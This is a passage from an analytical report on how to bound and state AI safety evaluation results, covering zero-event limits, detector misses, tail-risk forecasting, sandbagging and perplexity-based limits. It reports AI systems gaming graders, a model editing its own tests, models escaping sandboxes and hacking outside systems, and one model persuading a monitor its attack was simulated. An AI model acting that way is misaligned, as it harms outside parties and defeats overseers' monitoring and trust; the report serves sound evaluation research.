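| The system sees a preference in the prompt, suspects a test and plays along | Fine-tuning instils the preference, so the prompt doesn't mention it |
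| Later stages respond more strongly to every authority | Preferences between the parties other than the grader changed little |
| The grader's documents are more persuasive | Every stage read the same documents, so they can't explain a rise between stages |
| Later stages absorb documents better or reason for longer | Separate checks found that neither accounts for the rise |

The researchers also checked the method on copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI system, that they had trained to please a known party. It correctly identified the copies that favoured the grader and the leadership. The copy trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations. The researchers blame the weak training of that copy and note that it leaned more towards users than the original did. This is plausible, but a method biased towards the grader would give the same result.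 A better check used a copy trained by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that had learned to cheat by editing the tests that graded it. On short Python tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preferred way of building lists was 33 percentage points in the original system and 86 in the cheating one.

Fine-tuning may have changed more than the intended beliefs, and Højmark and colleagues did not broadly compare the systems before and after it. Reinforcement learning may also have taught the later versions more about graders, so that documents about graders seemed more relevant to their situation. This would still count as reward-seeking by the researchers' definition, but it would be less alarming than a growing desire for reward. The evidence for the rise comes from a single training run on mostly short tasks, and the versions without safety training are not the o3 that OpenAI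 released.

The experiment also can't show whether the system values reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further modification. Both motives lead it to please a grader it believes is present, but they could lead to very different behaviour once it believes no grader is watching. None of the documents described that situation.

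## Bounds on what was not seen

Many reassuring safety results are counts of zero. For example, monitors find no sabotage in 10,000 sessions, or red-teamers (people who attack an AI system to make it misbehave) get no harmful answer from 520 prompts. The true rate may still be above 0%, because a rare event can easily not occur in a limited number of trials. Evaluators can calculate how high the true rate could plausibly be.

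### No events in n trials

Suppose an event has probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no events in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance exactly 5%:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

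| Trials without an event | 95% upper limit | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 54 | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.58% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.03% |

A true rate above the limit would produce a count of zero less than 5% of the time.

The formula assumes that trials are independent, so the evaluator has to decide what counts as a trial. The first two rows come from *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (Zhu and Chang, 2026), which tested a fault detector on a simulated system. The detector raised no lasting false alarm on 20 fault-free components, which gives an upper limit of 13.9%, below the 20% that Zhu and Chang had decided in advance to tolerate. Counting each component once for every market condition tested gives 54 cases and a much lower limit. But Zhu and Chang base their claim on the 20 components, because testing one component under three conditions doesn't give three independent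 trials. They don't treat the roughly 3.5 million simulated episodes in their main experiment as independent either.

The trials must also come from the population the claim is about. Kaur describes an extreme case where a system misbehaves only on a kind of request that is almost absent from the test but makes up nearly all real use. Finding no misbehavior in the test then places no limit on the rate of misbehavior in real use. Kaur also compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries, which shows that they don't represent ordinary use. They may still represent real attacks, as their designers intended, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

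### Events that the detector misses

A count of zero means only that the detector flagged nothing. If it catches a share s of events, and which ones it misses is a matter of chance, the limit becomes

p_max ≈ 3 / (n × s)

With 10,000 sessions and a detector that catches 60% of events, the upper limit on the event rate rises from 0.03% to 0.05%. Over ten million uses, that allows about 5,000 events instead of 3,000. The 60% is itself an estimate. If evaluators got it by planting 50 cases, of which the detector caught 30, the true share could be as low as about 48%, which would allow about 6,200 events.

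Two searches by Anthropic in 2026 show how hard it is to know what a search has missed. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its systems had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI systems and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems.

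In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic explains that an AI agent had done the search and missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed them in August while collecting transcripts for METR, and a scan of that set turned up a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or worse severity.

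The first search supports conclusions only about the runs on its list, and the fourth incident was among the runs left off. If the 141,006 runs were independent, three incidents would give a 95% upper limit of about one in 18,000 for future runs. But all the incidents came from one outside partner's evaluations, where the same kind of configuration error had left internet access open, and one incident consisted of four runs that attacked the same company. The number of separate environments therefore matters more than the number of runs.

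For the second search, the rule of three gives an upper limit of one new incident per 160 million transcripts, but this figure is nearly meaningless because most of the 481 million transcripts probably offered no opportunity for such an incident. It is more useful to estimate how many incidents the scan could have missed. The scan found all four known incidents, but this is weak evidence of high sensitivity, since a scan that catches only 47% of incidents would find all four 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). At that sensitivity, the scan would have an 8% chance of missing all of four further incidents and a 4% chance of missing all of five. By the usual 5% standard, the result is therefore compatible with up to four more serious incidents in the archive. If the scan catches 90% of incidents, the result is compatible with up to one.

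Even this calculation is optimistic, because Anthropic knew about the four incidents when it designed the scan, and an incident of a different kind might be harder to find. Anthropic also tested a separate routine monitor on the earlier incidents. It flagged about half of Claude Opus 4.7's actions during its attack but only about 1% of Claude Mythos 5's, because Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor accepted this. With the written reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions too. A single value of s can't describe such a detector, because it misses the cases with the most persuasive excuses. The wide scan did find the Mythos 5 incident again, so it doesn't share this weakness completely. Planting altered copies of the incidents among the transcripts would give a better estimate of what the scan misses.

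### Forecasting rarer events than any seen

The rule of three uses only the fact that no failure occurred. Evaluators can learn more by measuring how close each test came to failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates the probability that a system gives a harmful answer to each query, which can be one in a million for a query that the system refuses every time it is tried. The paper then examines how the highest probability grows with the number of queries.

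They convert each probability p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and assume that among the highest scores

ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. The line comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, those values follow one of three distributions, and a straight line corresponds to the Gumbel distribution.

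For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁶ of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third. Under the straight-line assumption, it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in queries. The worst of 10,000 queries would then have a probability of about 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.2%, the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%, and the worst of a million about 6.5%.

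Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time.

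The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that figure and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. So the forecasts are usually good but occasionally too inaccurate to be useful, and nothing in a forecast shows which kind it is. Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is much easier to calculate than the probability of any useful instructions. A smaller test sampled whole answers and searched them for a key word. In 75% of cases in that test, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

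Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, examine two assumptions behind the method. The first is that the line stays straight far beyond the data. If it bends, the forecast can be too high or too low. The second is that the test contains the kinds of query that cause the worst failures. In one of their experiments, 0.32% of prompts were attacks optimised by computer against the system. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of them, while a set of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. A line fitted only to the ordinary prompts doesn't account for the optimised ones, so the forecast is too low.

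Jones and colleagues also tried the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven AI systems they tested. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts was almost two orders of magnitude too low for another 2,050, an extrapolation of less than tenfold. They suggest that their method could extend to billions of queries, but these results are a strong reason for caution about doing so.

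Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the AI system until its failures follow the line. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 and also lowered the worst risk. However, a system could learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for example by delaying a harmful statement until later in the reply. To check for this, the researchers sampled 8,064 longer replies in a game where the system had to keep a password secret. They found no leaks, compared with 388 before training. If the replies were independent, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.04% on the leak rate for prompts like these.

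Instead of extrapolating, evaluators can make rare failures common and correct for having done so. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, alter a system's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often. They then weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original system was to give it:

estimated rate = (1/k) × Σ [P_original(x) / P_altered(x)] × h(x)

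Here k is the number of sampled answers, and h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 if not. Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the altered system are harmful, and the original system was a thousand times less likely to give each of them. The estimate is then (50 / 500) / 1,000, or one in 10,000. Sampling the original system 500 times would most likely have produced no harmful answers, which would give an upper limit of 0.6% on the rate of harmful answers.

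Angell and colleagues also show how little one try per query can reveal. They gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open system, which answered 1.6% of them harmfully when asked once. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, and if it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, those errors alone would produce a figure of 63%. But the same judge found harmful answers to only 17.9% of the requests from another system, Olmo-3-7B, which implies a false-alarm rate of at most about 2 in 100,000 on that system's answers. Unless the judge wrongly flags Llama's answers far more often, most of the 74% is real.

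This method measures risk for the specific queries it is given, and small changes in wording can change that risk by orders of magnitude. It can also miss harmful answers that the altered system rarely gives. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous, even in a test.

### Success proves more than failure

A system has a capability if it succeeds under any one permitted condition, so a success sets a lower bound on capability, but a failure alone sets no upper bound. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give an example from software security. In its first test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of memory errors. Other researchers gave the same system better tools and instructions, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several.

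Evaluators can treat their failure to elicit a capability as an upper bound only if they assume that no one relevant to the risk could get much more out of the system than they did. For misuse, this means assuming that they can elicit more than potential attackers could. Evaluators can have advantages over attackers, such as access to versions without safety training and permission to fine-tune, but they lose these if the developer publishes the system or someone steals it. The assumption is harder to defend for a system that acts on its own, because the system might find uses for its abilities that no evaluator thought of.

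Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can't establish upper bounds on capabilities. This is right about bounds that hold without assumptions, but evaluators can partly test the assumption that their methods would elicit a capability if the system had it. Kaur recommends a *positive control*, which means applying the same methods to a system known to have the capability. If the methods bring it out nine times in ten, their failure on a new system is informative, but not if they bring it out only one time in ten.

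A positive control doesn't help much against deliberate underperformance (*sandbagging*), because the known system may perform at full ability while the new one holds back. More tests don't help much either. Kaur points out that if a system decides on one strategy once it infers that it is being tested, all its results depend on that decision. If a capable system has a 10% chance of hiding its skill throughout, it has at least a 10% chance of failing every test, however many there are. Failures can therefore reduce the odds that a system is capable by at most a factor of ten. Someone who starts with even odds that the system is capable can't get below a 9% probability.

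Fine-tuning on correct answers can make a system show a skill it was hiding. Barnett and Thiergart accept this for skills that people can demonstrate, such as finding known types of security flaw. This method doesn't work for skills beyond those of any human, because nobody can supply the correct answers.

Evaluators often report that they "cannot rule out" a capability. This means the evidence allows for a capability level above some threshold, even if their best guess is below it. METR (2026) considers it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 can fully automate AI research and development, but says it is uncertain. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July systems were low, but considers it plausible that those systems had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.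 The two judgments are compatible because an early warning threshold is supposed to be below the dangerous level.

The distance between the two levels is a safety margin. It has to cover any gains from better elicitation after the test and from further training before the next one. Suppose a developer believes that a system becomes dangerous when it can exploit 50% of a set of flaws, and adds safeguards when it scores 20%. GPT-4 Turbo's original score of 5% would have looked safe, although the system could reach 71%. Developers can better estimate the margin they need by retesting old systems with current tools and recording how much the scores rise. The largest rise is a more cautious guide than the average, though a new technique could still produce a larger one.

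Barnett and Thiergart also object that the ability a developer watches for as a warning may not appear first. If one improvement in training produces both the warning sign and the dangerous ability, the developer gets no advance notice, however large the margin.

### What red-teaming can prove

Kaur asks how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose the choice is between two hypotheses, that a system gives harmful answers at some suspected rate or at half that rate. The clean result divides the odds in favour of the higher rate by a factor that depends on the rate and the number of prompts. For a test with 520 prompts, Kaur's figures give:

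| Suspected rate | Chance of a clean result at that rate | Odds divided by | Prompts needed to divide the odds by ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 14 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59% | 1.3 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 95% | 1.03 | 46,049 |

A clean result is strong evidence against common harms but almost none against rare ones. Kaur assumes that no one could run more than 100,000 independent prompts. Even a clean result on that many would not halve the odds that a suspected harm exists if its suspected rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. A case for safety from harms that rare needs other evidence.

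Kaur also finds that at a suspected rate of 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful answer. Both results favour a rate of 0.5% over 1%, because a rate of 1% predicts about five harmful answers and 0.5% predicts two or three. A single harmful answer favours the suspected rate over half that rate only when the suspected rate is below about 0.27%.

The calculation also applies to skilled attackers who adapt as they go. It depends on how often the attack works on unsafe systems and how often it works on acceptable ones. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, since the chances of failure are 10% and 90%. If it instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable systems, its failure reduces the odds by a factor of only 1.5. These percentages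 are illustrative, but they show why an attack's success rate on unsafe systems alone is a poor guide to the value of a clean result. Kaur adds that an expert who tries a hundred prompts, each based on the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial needs a fresh start, with a different person or no memory of the first.

### Intervals from weak assumptions

Evaluators can also report the range of answers the data allow under minimal assumptions, then show how much each added assumption narrows that range. This approach, called *partial identification*, is mainly the work of the economist Charles Manski. He argues that stronger assumptions make a conclusion more precise but less credible.

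Kaur discusses a safety result from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, and four prompts produced a response that it judged more harmful than a plain refusal. Users receive single responses, so they would want the rate per response. Kaur says nobody can recover that rate from the card, but it can be bounded. If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to count, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2%. A single figure would require an assumption about how many of the five responses to each of those four prompts were harmful.

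The same reasoning applies to the 10,000 clean sessions, with a detector that catches 60% of events. Suppose those sessions represent 90% of real use, and nobody has tested the other 10%. The overall rate is

P = 0.9 × P_tested + 0.1 × P_untested

The first rate is at most 0.05%, by the earlier calculation. The second could be anything.

| Assumption about the untested tenth | Rate across all use | Events in ten million uses |
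|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 10% | Up to about 1 million |
| Its rate is at most 0.5%, ten times the limit for the rest | 0 to 0.095% | Up to 9,500 |
| The limit for the rest applies to it too | 0 to 0.05% | Up to 5,000 |
| As above, and the detector misses nothing | 0 to 0.03% | Up to 3,000 |
| The observed rate is the true rate everywhere | 0 | 0 |

Every row uses the same data. As with the limit on the neutrino mass, the precision comes partly from the assumptions. Testing more sessions of the same kind would barely change the 10% in the first row, because nearly all of it comes from the share of use that nobody examined.

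A developer deciding whether to release a system may not need the strongest assumption, even if a range from 0 to 10% looks too wide to be useful. If the developer can accept a rate of 0.1%, the second row is enough, and a critic has to argue that the untested tenth could have a rate above 0.5%. The developer can check that directly by reviewing 3,000 sessions from that tenth with the same detector. Finding nothing would lower the overall limit to about 0.06% without any assumption about how the two kinds of use compare.

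## How to state a claim that depends on a model

Ten thousand clean sessions can support an upper limit of 0.03% or 10%, depending on the assumptions made about the detector and untested kinds of use. If a developer publishes either limit without its assumptions, readers cannot judge it. Cosmologists have the same problem with the Hubble constant and neutrino masses, and they handle it fairly well through their reporting habits. AI evaluators can copy most of these habits, but differences between the two fields affect how much the habits help.

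### Cosmologists' habits in AI evaluation

Naming the measurement model takes a few words in both cosmology and AI evaluation. "In flat ΛCDM" is enough for a cosmologist because the label refers to an exact theory that any colleague can look up. "METR's standard curve" is nearly as exact, since METR publishes the formula and the code. "Assuming adequate elicitation" is vague, because it could mean a day of writing prompts or a month of fine-tuning. Evaluators have to describe what they did when no exact label exists.

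Outsiders used METR's raw results to refit its curve and found that the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was probably too high. Publishing results from such an early stage of the analysis is harder in AI safety than in astronomy, because published test tasks can end up in the training data of the next AI system, and transcripts of a successful attack might help attackers. A table that leaves out the tasks themselves avoids most of these risks. Refitting the curve takes little more than an identifier for each task, the time a human needs to complete it, and whether each attempt passed.

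Commercial secrecy is another obstacle. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR kept the right to disclose the redactions, and the report lists the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know that the conclusions rest on evidence they can't see. But much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't judge between them without seeing it.

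Once the data exist, refitting them with alternative models takes little work. Cosmologists mostly try versions of ΛCDM with one or two extra parameters, and any specialist could list these versions in advance. Evaluators have no agreed list, so a developer could try twenty curves and publish only the four that agree. Choosing the alternatives before seeing the results guards against this. The distance-ladder groups took a similar precaution when they voted on their methods before calculating anything.

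Most evaluators don't yet separate the kinds of uncertainty. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Most therefore left out even statistical uncertainty. Evaluators can put a number on some systematic errors, for example by having people re-mark a sample of transcripts. Others, such as the chance that the system held back, have no agreed number. It is better to describe these in words than to omit them or invent a figure.

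### Where the comparison breaks down

ΛCDM is a justified default because its six adjustable numbers account for the pattern of the CMB and much of how galaxies cluster. A value inferred under ΛCDM therefore gains support from other kinds of data. The curve behind the time horizon has no such support. METR's designers chose it because it was simple, and outsiders have shown that it fits poorly between two and 30 minutes. Unlike "given ΛCDM", which refers to a theory that might be true, "given the standard curve" refers to a convenient description that there is little reason to trust beyond the range of the data.

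Disagreements are also less informative without a theory. Estimates of 67 and 73 for the Hubble constant are a puzzle because ΛCDM implies they should be equal. METR's horizons are more than ten times as long as those inside OpenAI, but no theory predicted they would match, so the gap doesn't suggest that any particular assumption is wrong.

A measurement model that worked well for an AI system last year can fail this year without anyone having made a mistake. A developer can change an AI product's instructions, filters and tools within weeks and keep the name, so a claim about the product needs a version and a date. An AI system may also recognise a test, and developers may train their systems on whatever a popular test rewards. Ulurmak and Kurban cite an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, which found that on 29 of them the leading systems' scores had become so close that the benchmark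 hardly distinguished the systems.

The organisation that measures an AI system often also sells it, and a reassuring result can allow it to release the system. Dozens of small choices about prompts, graders and fitted curves can each be honest and still bias the result in the same direction. This is a reason to settle those choices in advance, to report the least favourable value when several are defensible, and to have outsiders check the work.

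Cosmologists can't rerun the universe with heavier neutrinos, so they test their methods on simulations. AI evaluators can rerun a system thousands of times, take away a tool, or train a copy to have a known tendency and see whether their method detects it. A study of reward-seeking in OpenAI's systems did this. Many untested assumptions in AI evaluation therefore could be tested but haven't been. When evaluators state a claim, they should distinguish these assumptions from ones that nobody knows how to test, because readers can reasonably ask the developer to test the former.

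### Limits based on a computed score

Some people would rather keep inferred quantities out of rules for companies. A speed limit, for example, is meant to prevent accidents, but it restricts speed, which a police officer can measure on the spot. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a proposed cap on the computing power that companies use to improve AI. Westover and Sheffield want a definition that still works when companies relabel their activities to escape it. They also want experts to agree on how it classifies an activity, even if they disagree about how useful the activity is. A rule about latent capability would do badly on both counts, since a company could always dispute the theory behind the estimate.

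OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, is the most prominent proposal of this kind. In it, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman propose limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits would loosen over time, and a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by *perplexity*, which they call the closest approximation to an AI system's IQ.

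Perplexity measures how badly an AI system predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the system gave the token that came next. If the system gives the right token a probability of 1/2 half the time and 1/8 the other half, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it were always choosing among four equally likely tokens. The logarithm of perplexity is the *loss*. Developers usually measure it after *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a system learns to predict a huge amount of text.

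Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist had made the case for this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argues that most AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from training a good predictor, so researchers should track progress in prediction. Perplexity also avoids most of the problems that make capability hard to measure. It needs no grader or elicitation, and the same network should give the same number on the same text every time.

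But the conclusions people draw from perplexity are still inferences. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines, which meet in February 2026, to the figures Pachocki published for 13 systems. The fitted loss falls by about 0.022 a year before that date and 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The individual losses are close to direct measurements, but the sevenfold difference depends on the choice of two straight lines and on a short recent period. The test text also came from OpenAI's own code, so a system trained on more similar code could improve its score without becoming better at predicting other text.

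Comparing losses across companies is harder still. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, explains that each company uses its own data and units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Even on the same text, losses per token are not comparable if companies divide the text into tokens differently. A system that gives each correct letter a probability of 1/2 has a perplexity of 2 per letter but 4 per pair of letters, for the same predictions. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set. The third party would have to report the loss per character or in some other common unit.

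Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

Pretraining loss misses everything a system learns afterwards through reinforcement learning. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply to a proposed AI speed limit, gives figures for four OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but Anthropic's overall capability scores for them were 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker system first. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that o3's loss was also roughly the same as GPT-4o's, although o3 scored 22 points higher.

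Kaplan's argument uses an inferred quantity, the capability score, to criticise perplexity, which is close to observed. This isn't a serious weakness, because he needs only the order of the systems, not the size of the gaps between them. But it shows that judging whether perplexity is a good basis for a limit requires a separate estimate of capability.

His next objection is that a developer could easily make the loss look worse without weakening the system. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a very capable system that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite on any text that contains a Z, because it gives tokens with a Z a probability of zero. In a milder version, one token in 1,000 contains a Z, and the system gives those tokens a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ instead of 1/4. The average loss then rises by about 0.23, enough to cancel a year and a half of progress at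 OpenAI's recent rate (if its figures use natural logarithms). An auditor would spot this trick at once. Larsen and colleagues worry more about cases where it is unclear what counts as cheating, such as when a company starts training its systems to predict several tokens at once.

Kaplan expects that limiting only pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Besides loss, he would track overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. All three are inferred, so tracking them would lose much of the simplicity that made perplexity attractive.

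Larsen and colleagues would still adopt the perplexity limit, as long as a reasonable third party judged compliance. They think the limit is harder to game than a company's own written argument that its system is safe, and that people could add to an incomplete standard later. That seems right, and it suggests that observed quantities can sensibly be used to trigger rules, though not to justify them. Speed limits are defensible because extensive records link speed to deaths, and nobody has a comparable record for perplexity. Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, but they say it should depend on whether people can still monitor what AI systems do, which is also an inferred property.

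### An explicit theory, or a range

An evaluator can report latent quantities and state the theory behind them. People who make decisions about an AI system need to know what it would do outside the test, and they can predict that only with a theory. For example, an evaluator might claim that success at arithmetic falls in a certain way as the number of steps increases. Unlike an average score, this claim predicts a success rate for 12-step problems, and a new test can prove it wrong.

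Researchers can also learn more from the same data by using an explicit theory. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), applied one family of statistical models to 22 AI systems on three benchmarks. The method estimates how hard each question is and how much of the variation comes from each source. According to NIST's *New Report*, the method often gave more precise estimates of uncertainty.

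An error bar calculated from a single theory doesn't account for the chance that the theory is wrong. That chance is small for the statistics of multiple-choice questions but large for theories of deception.

Evaluators can report the range of values that defensible measurement models give, in the spirit of Manski's partial identification. For example, five fits to METR's data put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 anywhere from 5 hours 20 minutes to 12 hours. If a company has promised extra safeguards for any system with a horizon above four hours, it must add them under all five fits, and nobody needs to settle which fit is best. If the promise applies above eight hours, the company must add them under two fits but not under the other three, so its decision depends on the choice of curve, which a single number would not show.

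The range depends on who decides which measurement models are "defensible". An opponent can widen it by adding a far-fetched model, and a developer can narrow it by excluding a plausible one. One remedy is to keep only the alternatives that predict held-out results about as well as the standard method does. This works for curves that predict results on available tasks, but not for competing assumptions about how a system behaves when it does not suspect it is being tested.

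A range over measurement models is not a confidence interval. All five fits use the same human times for most tasks, so an error in those times could put the true value outside the range. People will also quote whichever end of the range supports their argument.

Even so, a range seems the best default for published safety claims. Each value in it needs an explicit theory, so a range keeps the main advantage of stating a single theory. It also shows readers when disagreement between theories matters. For deception, defensible assumptions differ so much that a range covering them may be too wide to support any decision, which is useful to know before relying on a narrower figure.

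### What a complete statement contains

A complete statement has nine parts. The table fills them in for a typical sentence, "Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of 12 hours", using METR's figures and the outside analyses of them.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Quantity | The length of task, in the working time of skilled people new to the project, at which the system succeeds half the time |
| Conditions | This version of the system with METR's tools in early 2026, on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity |
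| Observed result | Passes and failures on 228 tasks, with several tries at each |
| Measurement model | A logistic curve in the logarithm of human time, with a separate slope for each AI system |
| Untested assumptions | That experts' guesses are right for the 29% of tasks without usable human times, including most of the longest ones |
| Interval, by kind of uncertainty | Statistical: 5.3 to 66 hours. Systematic: a factor of about 2.3 if METR's professionals are all unusually fast or slow |
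| Results under alternatives | 5 h 20 min to 12 hours across five fits. Counting people's failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47% |
| Range of validity | Self-contained tasks of up to about 30 hours that a program can mark |
| What would overturn it | Timings that show the longest tasks take people far less time than the experts guessed, or a success rate well below 50% on new 12-hour tasks |

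The conditions take up the most space, and evaluators often shorten them too much. When Encarnación and colleagues asked one OpenAI system each question three times under identical conditions, its answers disagreed on up to 21% of questions. A reported result is therefore incomplete unless it states whether the evaluator asked once or took the best of three.

Misbehaviour rates need the same treatment. A developer might write that "the system broke out of its sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios", the published figure for Claude Mythos 5.2. Suppose, for the example, that there were 1,000 scenarios and that nobody had checked the grader. A complete version could read:

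> In a deliberately weakened sandbox, this version of the system used outside passwords or files in 31 of 1,000 scenarios, with one try at each. If the scenarios are independent and a fair sample of their kind, the rate in such tests is between 2.2% and 4.4% (95% interval, sampling error only). Nobody has checked how many cases the grader misses. The system often suspected it was being tested, and nobody has measured how that suspicion affected its behavior. If suspicion had no effect, the rate without suspicion is also about 3%. If it suppressed escapes as strongly as a one-line warning suppressed cheating in another experiment, the rate without suspicion is about 15%. None of these figures applies to ordinary use. If researchers suppressed the system's recognition of tests and found a much higher rate, that would overturn the claim that it rarely escapes.

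"We cannot rule out that the system has dangerous hacking skills" is even less informative than a bare 3.1%, because it is also true of a system that nobody has tested. With invented numbers, a complete version might be:

> The system exploited 12 of 60 known software flaws, or 20%, with the developer's best tools and ten tries at each flaw. The developer considers a score of 50% dangerous. If the flaws are a fair sample, sampling error alone gives a range of 12% to 32%. The same methods revealed this skill in nine of ten systems known to have it. When the developer retested older systems with newer tools, their scores rose by a factor of 1.5 on average and 3 at most. Similar gains would raise this system's score to 30% with the average increase or 60% with the largest. Nobody has tested whether the system deliberately underperformed. The finding applies for six months, to attackers who can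 prompt the system but can't train it further. If fine-tuning on similar flaws left the score below 25%, the developer would withdraw the warning.

This version also shows why the developer can't rule out the danger. Sampling error could raise the estimate only to 32%, so testing another thousand flaws would not help. The developer is unsure how well the model would perform with better tools, and could reduce that uncertainty with more work on elicitation.

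### What existing guidance asks for

The idea of making developers state their assumptions goes back at least to *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024). The paper lists three assumptions behind any claim that an existing AI system lacks dangerous capabilities. Evaluators must have thought of all the relevant ways the system could cause harm, failure at the test tasks must imply failure at the dangerous ones, and evaluators must have adequately elicited the system's capabilities. Forecasts about future systems need seven more assumptions, such as that warning signs appear well before the danger.

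Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify these assumptions, except where publication would help attackers, and to have outside experts review them. If the justification is inadequate, they want development to stop. They also say that several of the assumptions can't be justified at present, especially for AI systems that act on their own, so applying their rule strictly would halt much of today's frontier development. Critics who reject that outcome will probably reject the rule. Requiring developers to publish their assumptions is useful even without the rule about stopping. But *Declare and Justify* treats each assumption as either justified or not. It doesn't ask for intervals or for results under other measurement models, so a reader can't see how much the conclusion would change if an assumption were slightly wrong.

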